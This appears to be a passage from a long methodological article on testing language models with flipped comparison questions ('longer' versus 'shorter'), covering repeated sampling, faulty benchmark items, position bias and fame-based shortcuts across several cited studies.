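Raising the temperature more than doubled the share of questions on which the small model was unsure but lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. Accuracy can therefore stay steady even when many individual answers are unstable. The larger model was usually sure even when it was wrong, which is consistent with stable false beliefs but also with a fixed preference for one option.

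If a model answers each question once, it may name the same river both times because it is stuck on that river or because it guessed. Asking each question ten times usually shows which. A model that is stuck on the Nile names it about ten times for "longer" and about ten times for "shorter". A model that guesses names each river about five times per question, and gives the same answer nine or ten times only about 2 percent of the time. A model that understands "longer" but guesses at "shorter" names the Nile about ten times for "longer" and about five times for "shorter". Repeated asking can therefore separate the two explanations that fitted the invented totals equally well. Arcuschin and colleagues also sampled each question repeatedly, partly for this reason.

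Averaging repeated answers also makes the comparison between wordings more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes noise caused by a model varying its answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, but that was usually the larger one when Wang compared models on the same questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 8 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant, and averaging cut this to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to two wordings given to one model. However, averaging can't correct for unrepresentative pairs.

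Repeating the same prompt can't replace the paraphrase baseline. At temperature zero, a model may give the same answer to a given wording every time, even if a trivial rewording would change it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) tests how consistently language models grade texts. One small Llama model always gave a summary the same coherence rating when the prompt was identical, but changed about a third of its ratings when the prompt was reworded. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the variation from repeated sampling, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

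In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) tested a different sort of reversal. They gave models a problem with several possible answers and asked which were correct, then which were incorrect. GPT-4 once picked option C as correct and then listed C among the incorrect answers. On 5,000 maths problems, GPT-4's inconsistency score was about 39 out of 100. The score varied by about 0.3 over five runs and stayed between 37 and 39 when they reworded the prompts.

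A stable score doesn't establish their conclusion that the inconsistency is systematic. Someone answering by coin toss would also get nearly the same score on every run of 5,000 questions, while contradicting themselves on different questions each time. They also found that models with little random or paraphrase inconsistency could still contradict themselves a lot after a reversal, which is better evidence. This is still hard to interpret, because some of the weaker models often returned blank or incomplete answers, which made them look stable.

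### Faulty questions

A mistake in a flipped pair can make a correct comparison look like a failure. The kind of apparent failure depends on the mistake, as these invented examples show.

| Fault | Example | What a careful answerer does | How the mixture calculation counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Two films came out on the same day, but the key expects "no" and then "yes" to "Did this one come out later?" | Says "no" both times | Stuck |
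| Flip that doesn't reverse the answer | A program changes "longer" to "not shorter" and reverses the key | Names the longer river both times | Stuck |
| Ambiguous property | One city has more people and the other covers more land | May name the same city as "bigger" by population and "smaller" by area | Stuck, if the key goes by population |
| Wrong facts in the key | A database has two rivers' lengths the wrong way round | Gives two true answers that the key marks wrong | Stable false belief |

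Unnatural flips are harder to classify. Asai and Hajishirzi's question about who has "less scope of profession" has an answer, but hardly anyone would ask it. A reader might reasonably take "less" for a mistake and answer the more natural question.

McNemar's test can't distinguish faulty questions from a real effect of wording. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs have a flip that doesn't reverse the answer. A model that never made a mistake would be scored as right on both questions in 950 pairs and on only the original question in the other 50. Then z would be 7.1, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the model favors the original wording. The problem gets worse as models improve, because their own errors become rarer while the faulty questions remain.

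Bellibatlu found a fault like this in an earlier version of JudgeSense. The benchmark asked models to judge whether a response was factually correct, using several wordings that were supposed to be equivalent. In most of them, "yes" meant that the response was accurate, but one asked whether it contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite. The benchmark therefore contained flipped pairs but scored them as paraphrases. The scoring program checked only whether the model gave the same word each time, so a model that answered both questions correctly was marked inconsistent. Another language model had checked the wordings for equivalence and rejected only 6 of the 125 factuality pairs, although the reversed wording appeared in many more.

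The mistake came to light because every model tested had nearly the same failure rate. Bellibatlu has since withdrawn the data behind the exact figure but stands by the inference that a rate that doesn't vary between models comes from the benchmark. The inference is sensible, since models of different sizes from different companies are unlikely to share a weakness to the same degree. It isn't conclusive, because models trained on similar text could share a bias. It's also necessary to read the questions they all fail, and in this case the reversed wording was obvious.

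Faults don't always produce such a clear signal. While rebuilding the benchmark, Bellibatlu found that some of the same responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels. A model that judged them correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the questions about which response people preferred. In another part, the choice of wording alternated in step with the correct answers, so a program could have answered every question correctly from the wording alone. The labels and summary statistics looked normal in both cases. The faults showed up only in checks of what a program with no understanding would score and whether any simple rule predicted the answers.

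## Could the model be choosing by position?

Changing "longer" to "shorter" leaves the two rivers in the same order. A model that always names the first option will therefore answer "the Danube" to "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and again to "Which river is shorter, the Danube or the Nile?" It will give identical answers to every pair in a test, whatever the comparing word. If the questions come with a passage, the flip also leaves the articles in the same order, so a habit of answering from the first article has the same effect. (A yes-or-no question has no list of options, but answer-word bias can do the same thing there.)

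### What the lean towards the original wording adds

Asai and Hajishirzi based their inference partly on the fact that the repeated answer was usually right for the original question, which position bias alone doesn't predict. Suppose the correct answer to the original question comes first in half of the pairs. A model that always names the first option is right only on the original question in that half and only on the flipped question in the other half. The two counts are equal, so McNemar's test finds no difference.

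This changes if the correct answers favour one place. Let c be the share of original questions whose correct answer is in the model's preferred place. For a model that goes only by position:

- original-only share = c
- flipped-only share = 1 − c
- difference = 2c − 1

With 1,000 pairs and c at 60 percent, 600 pairs would be original-only and 400 would be flipped-only. McNemar's z would be 6.3, even though the wording has no effect on this model.

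We can also calculate how unbalanced a dataset would have to be for position bias to explain a published result. Tafjord and colleagues found a 42.8-point gap between BERT's scores on original and flipped QuaRTz questions. For position bias to produce that gap, the original question's correct answer would have to be in the model's preferred position in at least 74 percent of the pairs with repeated answers. For RoBERTa on HotpotQA comparisons, the rough estimates given earlier imply at least 62 percent. A 74–26 split would be a serious flaw in a dataset, but a 62–38 split could arise just because question writers tend to mention the answer first, so for HotpotQA someone would have to count how often the correct answer appears in each position.

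Counting is unnecessary if the researcher asks every question in both orders. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, a study of multiple-choice tests, that putting every option in every position equally often also spreads the correct answers evenly across positions. A model that always names the first river then produces exactly as many original-only pairs as flipped-only ones.

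### Four prompts for each pair

Crossing the two wordings with the two orders gives four prompts. The choice of rivers also matters, because the Nile is both longer and better known than the Danube. A model that picks the more famous river and a model that always picks the longer one will both answer "the Nile" every time. Telling these models apart requires a pair in which the more famous river is shorter. For example, the Thames is about 346 kilometres long, while the Vilyuy, a Siberian river that few people outside Russia have heard of, is about 2,650.

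| Account | Longer: Thames or Vilyuy? | Longer: Vilyuy or Thames? | Shorter: Thames or Vilyuy? | Shorter: Vilyuy or Thames? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves the comparison | Vilyuy | Vilyuy | Thames | Thames |
| Position bias, first option | Thames | Vilyuy | Thames | Vilyuy |
| Position bias, second option | Vilyuy | Thames | Vilyuy | Thames |
| Entity prior for the better-known river | Thames | Thames | Thames | Thames |
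| Compares the lengths but ignores the comparing word | Vilyuy | Vilyuy | Vilyuy | Vilyuy |

Every account except the one in which the model resolves the comparison predicts two correct answers out of four, so accuracy can't distinguish between those accounts. The usual two-prompt test isn't much better. If the Thames always comes first, a model that picks the first option gives the same answers as one that prefers famous rivers, and a model that picks the second option gives the same answers as one that ignores the comparing word.

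Reversing the order without changing the wording isn't enough either. *Aligning with Logic* measures commutativity, which is whether a judgement stays the same when the two items are swapped, and a model that names the Thames all four times gets a perfect score. Lehmann and colleagues, who found that order of mention was the strongest of the shortcuts they tested, used a fuller version of the design. They used three templates asking for the higher value and three asking for the lower, each in both orders, which makes 12 prompts per pair.

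One pair of rivers isn't enough to show how a model chooses, because four answers have 16 possible combinations and a model answering at random would match one of the five rows 31 percent of the time. A model's answers can also fit a mix of the accounts. Suppose a model compares the lengths when asked which river is longer but picks the first option when asked which is shorter. It answers Vilyuy, Vilyuy, Thames, Vilyuy. It would get both questions right if tested only with the Thames first, but if tested only with the Vilyuy first, it would give the same answer to both and be right only on the original, a pattern that Asai and Hajishirzi took as a sign of surface matching.

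A model's probabilities can contain information that doesn't show in its answers. Suppose a model is asked whether the Thames or the Vilyuy is longer, and it gives the Thames a probability of 90 percent when the Thames comes first and 5 percent when it comes second. It names the first river both times. Ok and colleagues tested an existing method that multiplies each option's probabilities in the two orders and picks the option with the larger product. The Thames gets 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the Vilyuy gets 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the method picks the Vilyuy. If the same calculation for "shorter" picked the Thames, the comparing word would be affecting the model even though all four of its answers followed position. In their tests, however, the method made answers more stable partly by picking the same wrong option in every order.

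### When position takes over in training

Chan and colleagues asked comparison questions in both wordings and both orders and followed the answers through training. They tested OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, using 26 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of each. The nine comparisons included the areas of countries, the birth years of people and the box-office takings of films. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is", and the model's choice was the name it gave the higher probability.

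To find out what drove the choices, they fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

P(model names the first entity) = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the two names had appeared in the training text so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true values, such as the two areas, and σ turns any number into a probability. Swapping the names reverses the sign of both logarithms but leaves b unchanged, so b measures the lean towards whichever name comes first, or towards the second if b is negative. They tried many other features, such as how often the two names occurred together, and these three gave the best fit. They measured the importance of each one by how much the regression's accuracy dropped when they left it out.

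During training, the model's answers depended first on frequency, then on position, and then on the true values. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of 18 tests (nine comparisons, each with two wordings). These included eight of the nine tests that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. At that stage, the model mostly chose the more frequent name whether the question asked for the larger or the smaller value.

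On questions about country area, position then became the main influence on answers at every model size, and it remained so in the two smaller models through the end of training. The true values became the main influence after about 1 trillion training tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model and about 400 billion in the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller models didn't choose by position alone, since they finished training at 61 and 65 percent accuracy, and position alone would have given them 50 percent.

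Because they asked each question in both orders, Chan and colleagues could also sort pairs by what the model did when the names changed places. These are some of the results for the 32-billion model, in percent of pairs:

| Comparison | Tokens seen | First name both times | Second name both times | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 84 billion | 0.1 | 72.5 | 19.5 | 7.9 |
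| Film box office | 1 trillion | 42.3 | 0.3 | 43.2 | 14.2 |
| University founding year | 1 trillion | 0.9 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| University student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.2 | 0.3 | 53.2 | 9.3 |
| Country area | 5 trillion | 8.2 | 4.6 | 78.1 | 9.1 |

Most of these rows were chosen because position had a strong effect there, with country area included as a contrast, so the table isn't typical of the model as a whole. It does show how much position can affect the answers. On student numbers, the fully trained model's answer depended on the order of the names in 37.5 percent of pairs. Its accuracy was still about 72 percent because it got half credit for those pairs, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion.

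The model nearly always leaned towards the second name on questions about birth years and the first on questions about box office, so a researcher can't measure one position bias for a model and subtract it from the results on every topic.

All of these rows use the wording that asks for the larger value (the later year, for dates). "Right in both orders" therefore includes pairs on which the model would name the larger thing even if asked for the smaller. Identifying those pairs requires the other two of the four prompts, which ask for the smaller value. When asked which university was founded more recently, the model was wrong in both orders almost as often as it was right. A preference for famous names may be part of the reason, since many of the most famous universities are old.

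The OLMo-2 results can't show what ended the position phase, because those models differ in size and nobody varied their training text. To find out, Chan and colleagues trained small models (163 million parameters) from scratch on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with different amounts of text that stated correct comparisons.

| Share of comparison text | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | Position took over from frequency and stayed dominant to the end |
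| 0.1% | A shorter position phase, with the true values starting to matter after about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | No position phase, with the true values starting to matter within 1,000 steps |

So small models could learn to compare if they saw enough examples, and otherwise chose by position. In a further run, a fifth of the country pairs were left out of the comparison text, and the true values came to affect the answers about as much on those pairs as on the rest, which suggests that memorising the stated comparisons doesn't fully explain the result.

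The frequency phase had a different cause. It peaked at step 200 and was over by step 1,000, regardless of how much comparison text there was. It became much weaker when Chan and colleagues chose ordinary text that mentioned all countries about equally often, and nearly vanished when the comparison text did too. The models also learned to compare soonest under those conditions. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't control.

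In all of these experiments, the regression uses the true areas and dates, not the ones the model would give if asked. A model that compared mistaken areas or dates would therefore appear to rely on comparison less than it did.

### Position bias in larger models

Larger models are less sensitive to position on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but the decline is uneven. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy. That difference would be zero for a model unaffected by position.

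| Model | Answering directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

(Differences are in percentage points.)

Writing out the reasoning helped more reliably than increasing model size. It reduced the difference for six of the eight models, whereas the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, when answering directly, did worse than the one with 8 billion. Li and colleagues also tested a prompt with five worked examples before the question, and the smallest model's accuracy was 56.9 points lower when the correct answer was B than when it was A. They describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune, based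 on tests of two DeepSeek models.

English was the easiest case. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point difference in Chinese, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a 29.5-point difference in Arabic.

These figures don't transfer directly to questions about two rivers. Each position in MMLU also has a letter, so a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for the first option. A difference in accuracy can also understate how many answers depend on order, because opposite biases cancel out. For example, in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with a model comparing statements in pairs, reversing the order changed the preferred statement in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another. In the first study, the model tended to prefer whichever statement came second, while in the other it had almost no overall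 preference for either position. Repeating an identical request changed the choice only 1.4 percent of the time, so most of the order effect wasn't random variation.

Position seems to matter most when a model has little other basis for choosing. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 multiple-choice tests and found that more accurate models changed fewer of their answers when the options were reordered. For a given model and test, the changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first typically had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85 percent of the time. This is consistent with models using position to break ties, though Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the changes.

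Models have even less basis for choosing in matters of taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film. The share of choices that followed position ranged from 8 to 84 percent across 27 runs, with a median of 40 percent. The effect of position varied even for a single model. In two runs on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first film description 11 percent of the time and then 49 percent.

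If models use position to break ties, its effect should reappear in strong models when the comparison is hard enough, and it does. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models two nearly identical plans for a machine-learning experiment, one with a deliberate flaw, and asked which was sounder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66 percent of the time when each order was scored separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43 percent of pairs. A pair that is right in only one order earns half credit in the first score, so the model must have switched plans when the order changed on twice the difference, or about 46 percent of pairs. For the stronger Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, the same calculation gives about one pair in six.

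So the near-immunity to position bias that Li and colleagues found on MMLU doesn't extend to every comparison a reasoning model might face. The test does exaggerate the bias relative to an ordinary mix of questions, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models. They also estimate from human checks that about 14 percent of the pairs aren't valid, and when two plans are equally sound, choosing by position is no worse than choosing any other way.

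The researchers also checked whether Opus 4.6 was just lucky on the pairs it got right in only one order. They had another model read its explanations for those correct choices, and that model judged that 92 percent of the explanations identified the planted flaw. Although a model can make up a justification for a choice it made on other grounds, it can't describe a hidden flaw it hasn't found. So in most of these pairs, Opus 4.6 noticed the flaw in one order but still chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed.

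## Could the model be naming the better-known thing?

If a model answers "the Nile" to both wordings of the question, whichever river comes first, it may favor the Nile as the better-known river (an entity prior). The order of the rivers can't explain the answer.

Fame can also affect the answers in a way that a flipped pair doesn't detect. Suppose a model treats the better-known river as the longer one. It will answer "the Nile" when asked for the longer river and "the Danube" when asked for the shorter. This is called a *signed popularity rule* because flipping the question reverses the answer, as a minus sign would. The rule uses the comparing word but no information about length, so it doesn't resolve the comparison either.

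| Pair | Question | Correct answer | Entity prior | Signed popularity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile, Danube | Longer? | Nile | Nile | Nile |
| Nile, Danube | Shorter? | Danube | Nile | Danube |
| Thames, Vilyuy | Longer? | Vilyuy | Thames | Thames |
| Thames, Vilyuy | Shorter? | Thames | Thames | Vilyuy |

The signed rule gets both questions right for the Nile and the Danube, and both wrong for the Thames and the Vilyuy. Under the mixture calculation, the first pair would count as resolved and the second as a stable false belief. If the better-known river is the longer one in 65 percent of pairs, a model that follows only this rule gets both questions right for 65 percent of pairs, even if it has no information about any river's length.

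### Why an entity prior can favour the original wording

Larger things tend to be better known. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain why in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, which concerns human judgement. Newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so people are more likely to have heard of the large ones. Few people know the population of a foreign city, but having heard of it is a clue to its size.

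If people also tend to ask which of two things is larger, a model that always gives the more famous name will usually be right on the original question and wrong on the flipped one. Let h be the share of original questions that ask for the larger thing and a the share of pairs in which the better-known thing is the larger. If the two are unrelated, then for a model with a pure entity prior:

- original-only share = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)
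- flipped-only share = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a
- difference = (2h − 1)(2a − 1)

The difference is zero if h or a is one half, so a preference for famous names favours the original wording only if the questions and fame each lean in one direction.

Lehmann and colleagues measured a for ten kinds of comparison, using a popularity ranking built from page views. The more popular thing was larger in 68 percent of their country pairs, 63 percent of city pairs and 61 percent of river pairs. The figure was 50 percent for building heights. It was only 24 percent for the atomic numbers of elements, because light elements such as carbon and oxygen are better known than most heavy ones.

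If every original question asked for the longer river, a model with an entity prior would therefore get only the original right in 61 percent of pairs and only the flipped version right in 39 percent. That is close to RoBERTa's result on HotpotQA, where at least 62 percent of its repeated answers were right for the original wording. If only 80 percent of the originals asked for the larger thing, the better-known thing would have to be the larger one in about 70 percent of pairs to match that result. So an entity prior could produce the HotpotQA pattern, but nobody has checked whether it did. Many of the HotpotQA questions are about dates, and it isn't obvious whether the more famous of two people is more likely to have been born first.

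How often people ask for the larger thing is also uncertain. In *Fast and Frugal Framing Effects?*, McCloy, Beaman and colleagues think people probably need to find the highest value more often than the lowest, but say they have no data on this.

### Which shortcut do people use?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer named the human version of this shortcut the *recognition heuristic*. A person who recognises only one of two things infers that it has the higher value. They asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans did, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio.

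As they define it, the heuristic is a signed rule, because it yields a belief about which thing is larger and both answers follow from that belief. But the city question asked only for the larger population, as did the questions in an experiment where 21 students in Chicago compared German cities. The students chose a city they had heard of over one they hadn't in 273 of 296 cases, even after learning that the familiar city had no top-division football team, which is a sign of a smaller population. Someone who just preferred familiar names would have made the same choices.

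McCloy and colleagues separated the two possibilities by asking for the smaller thing as well. They paired English towns such as Ipswich and Burnley with invented ones such as Las Besas, and in other tests paired famous rich people with obscure ones. They counted only the pairs in which a participant recognised exactly one name. Converting their results into the percentage of choices that went to the recognised name gives:

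| Test | "Larger" or "richer" | "Smaller" or "poorer" |
|---|---|---|
| Towns, separate groups | 62 | 47 |
| Wealth, separate groups | 89 | 16 |
| Towns, same people | 69 | 43 |
| Wealth, same people | 85 | 14 |

The two figures in each row would be equal under an entity prior and would add up to 100 under a signed rule. They add up to between 99 and 112, so people's choices were much closer to a signed rule, though people also slightly favoured the familiar name in three of the four tests.

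Another explanation for the towns test with separate groups is that people may have used recognition to pick the larger town but guessed when asked for the smaller one. Participants asked for the smaller town followed the heuristic no more often than chance. McCloy and colleagues argue that it is easier to infer that a familiar town is large than that an unfamiliar one is small. In the later towns test, only the people who found the inference about familiar towns more plausible showed a reliable difference between the wordings. A third possibility for language models, then, is that fame affects their answers to "larger" questions but not to "smaller" ones.

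### Comparing a model's answers with its own numbers

Lehmann and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of fame in language-model comparisons. They tested ten open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, OLMo-2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The properties were:

- the populations of countries and of cities
- the lengths of rivers, the elevations of mountains and the heights of buildings
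- the capacities of stadiums and the student numbers of universities
- the atomic numbers of elements, the hotness of chilli peppers and people's social media followings

For most of these, they took about 1,000 of the best-known examples. They paired each with one random partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half, so that some comparisons were close and others easy. They put each pair into the 12 prompts, which combine each direction of the question with each order of the names.

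They also asked each model for the values themselves, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres. They worded each question three ways and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. They could then score both the model's direct comparisons and the comparisons implied by its numbers.

On average, ranking two things by a model's own numerical estimates was more accurate than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models were barely above chance on direct comparisons, though their estimates would have ranked the same things substantially better. Larger models did better on direct comparisons, but not always because they knew more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave more accurate estimates than some much larger models but still did worse than them on direct comparisons.

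This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low score would be, because the models could produce the relevant facts when asked for them. But it doesn't prove that they had the same numbers available while comparing. Their estimates varied with the wording of the request, especially in the smaller models, so a comparison might draw on a different one.

### Separating fame from order and knowledge

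A model that compares lengths correctly will name the famous river often, since famous rivers tend to be long. Lehmann and colleagues therefore needed a set of questions in which fame and length were unrelated. For each question they recorded whether:

- the larger thing was the more popular one
- the larger thing came first in the prompt
- the larger thing's name had the closer association with words such as "longest" and "largest"
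- the model's own numbers ranked the two things correctly

They measured word association with *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that reflect which words occur in similar contexts. Word association can be a misleading cue to size. The 113-kilometre Mystic River in Massachusetts was more strongly associated with words for large size than the 256-kilometre Bega River in Australia.

Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations. For each prompt template, Lehmann and colleagues counted the questions in the rarest combination and sampled that many from each of the others. In the resulting subset, each feature is present in half of the questions and unrelated to the other three. This balancing discards a lot of data. For country populations, it left eight of the ten models with fewer than 100 of the more than 4,000 questions, or about one for each combination and template.

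They then measured each feature's effect with a *risk ratio*, a statistic from epidemiology:

risk ratio = accuracy when the feature is present / accuracy when it is absent

A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Suppose a model's average accuracy on the balanced questions is 60 percent and its ratio for popularity is 1.2. It is then right about 65.5 percent of the time when the larger thing is more popular and 54.5 percent when the larger thing is less popular.

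| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Up to almost 2 (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Correct numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models |

In most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's numbers were right. Popularity and word association had weaker effects, but they appeared in models of every size.

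These ratios aren't suitable for comparing models. An increase of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 if the accuracy without the feature is 50 percent, but only 1.125 if it is 80 percent. Lehmann and colleagues make the same point, and it matters most for the feature based on the model's numbers, because each model's numbers are wrong on a different set of questions.

They also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain each effect away. To explain away the order effect in the smallest Qwen3 model, the factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.28 with both the order of the names and the correctness of the answer. For the popularity and word association effects, roughly 1.1 to 1.6 would be enough, so those two results are much less secure.

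### Which use of fame do the results show?

Lehmann and colleagues describe the popularity effect as a persistent "fame implies bigger" heuristic, which is a signed rule. Their data could test this description against an entity prior. When the famous river is the longer one, a signed rule should help on both "longer" and "shorter" questions about the pair, while an entity prior should help on "longer" questions and hurt on "shorter" ones.

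The paper's appendices report overall accuracy separately for "larger" and "smaller" questions, but they break down the popularity effect only by property and model, so each popularity figure combines both kinds of question. The invented models below all have an average accuracy of 60 percent and show what combining the questions can hide.

| Model's use of fame | "Longer", famous river longer | "Longer", famous river shorter | "Shorter", famous river longer | "Shorter", famous river shorter | Combined risk ratio |
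|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed rule | 65% | 55% | 65% | 55% | 1.18 |
| Entity prior | 75% | 45% | 45% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Both | 80% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 1.18 |
| Fame affects only "longer" questions | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 1.18 |

The entity prior cancels out because it raises accuracy on one wording by as much as it lowers it on the other. The combined ratio is then 1, even though fame changes the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points on each wording. The ratio can exceed 1 only if fame affects the model's answers differently on the two wordings. The observed ratios of 1.1 to 1.25 are therefore evidence of something like a signed rule, perhaps one that works only on "larger" questions, as in the towns experiment.

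The same ratios give no estimate of how large any entity prior is. They also don't explain identical answers, because a model that follows a signed rule gives different answers when the question is flipped.

The cancellation also complicates the finding that order was the strongest shortcut. The effect of position bias reverses with the wording too, but Lehmann and colleagues allowed for this by measuring the size of the order effect regardless of its direction. They kept the direction of the popularity effect, so an entity prior as strong as the position bias could have cancelled out and gone unnoticed.

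Chan and colleagues found some evidence of an entity prior in their pretraining study, though in models that had only begun training. At that stage, OLMo-2 models mostly answered with the more frequent name, even when the question asked for the smaller value.

A signed effect also doesn't prove that a model reasons from fame to size. Suppose a model overestimates the lengths of famous rivers whenever it compares them, then compares its estimates correctly. Its mistakes would look the same as those of a model with a signed popularity rule. Balancing the questions by the numbers a model gives when asked directly reduces this problem, but its comparisons may depend on different numbers.

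Lehmann and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to be lower on "smaller" questions than on "larger" ones, though the difference shrank as models got bigger and was negligible for the largest Qwen3 model. An entity prior, or preference for famous names, could contribute to this difference but can't explain why it runs the same way for elements as for countries. On the full set of questions, where fame is not balanced, a pure entity prior would score 68 percent on "Which country has a larger population?" and 32 percent on the reverse. For elements, it would score 24 percent on "higher atomic number" and 76 percent on "lower". Trouble with the word "smaller" could explain the difference in both cases.

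### Predicting a model's choices without its numbers

The balanced questions show the effect of each cue separately, but not how well the cues together account for a model's choices. To measure that, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a regression like the one Chan and colleagues used, again with a constant term for position bias. Its two inputs were whether the first thing was the more popular and whether its name was more strongly associated with words for large size. The regression did not use the true values or the model's estimates.

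The regression correctly predicted between 59 and 70 percent of choices, depending on the model. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own numbers did. For larger models, their own numbers were the better predictor, although the regression stayed competitive.

The comparison slightly favors the surface cues, because the regression had learned from other choices by the same model and the numerical prediction didn't use them. The figure for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 59 percent, isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the surface cues beat the numbers there mostly because the numbers predicted so little.

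The regressions could also show which shortcut the models used, because Lehmann and colleagues fitted one for each template. A positive weight on popularity for "longer" and a negative weight for "shorter" would indicate a signed rule, while positive weights for both would indicate an entity prior. Lehmann and colleagues report the regressions' accuracy but not these weights.

On questions where the models' own numerical estimates and the surface cues predicted different choices, models were usually right when they followed their estimates and often wrong when they followed the cues. The larger models followed their estimates more when the two numbers were far apart. For the largest models, the average gap between the estimates, on a logarithmic scale, was about 0.79 standard deviations wider when the model followed its estimates than when it followed the cues. For models with about 1 billion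 parameters, the difference was only 0.04. The larger models also relied more on their estimates when these were accurate and changed little with the wording of the question.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts, but a model could produce the same pattern without choosing between strategies. Suppose it always adds up the evidence from its numbers and from the surface cues, with fixed weights. The numbers would outweigh the cues when the lengths are far apart, and the cues would determine the answer when the lengths are close. Their analysis is descriptive, as they acknowledge, and doesn't separate these explanations.

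In cases where the numbers and the cues favored the same answer, the researchers swapped the names and asked again. Smaller models often changed their answer in the way the regression predicted, so the order of the names had probably decided the original answer. Nearly every model kept its answer in about 30 percent of these cases, even though the regression now predicted the other one. Those answers probably depended on the numbers or on other knowledge about the two things.

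### What happens when the models write out their reasoning

In all of these results, the models answered immediately. Lehmann and colleagues also had the three Qwen3 models reason in writing for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. On the balanced questions, the effects of popularity, order and word association became negligible in the models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the smallest model, popularity and word association mattered about as much as before, and order still had a strong effect.

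Agreement with the numbers was still far from complete. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that some models seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Others skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens before answering.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from how it was measured. When asked directly for the heights, the largest Qwen3 model gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis, in the United States, and 1,686 for Grand Colombier, in France. When reasoning about which was lower, it gave 1,482 metres for Mount Davis and 1,547 for Grand Colombier, and correctly answered Mount Davis. That answer contradicts the first pair of heights but follows from the second. Such a case counts as inconsistent even though the model appears to have compared two heights and chosen the lower, as asked.

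The same model's reasoning about the rivers Breg and Krka came close to stating a signed popularity rule. The model wrote that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and popular with tourists, which would make sense if it were the longer river, since longer rivers can have more such features. It also gave rough lengths, with little confidence, and answered that the Breg was shorter. This was correct, but the model's direct estimates had the Breg as the longer river. If the question had asked for the longer river, the same argument would have led to the Krka, and the model would have passed the flipped-pair test partly because of the Krka's reputation.

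### Removing the question

An entity prior is one of the shortcuts a model can use to pick an option without using the question. Researchers had already found that language models could score better than chance on multiple-choice tests when they saw only the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, asked whether this ability explained the scores models got when they also saw the question.

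They built a test from pairs of questions with the same two options but different right answers. In one pair, the options were "the sun" and "the rain", and each was the right answer to one of the questions. As with a flipped pair, a model that always prefers the same option gets exactly one of the two questions right.

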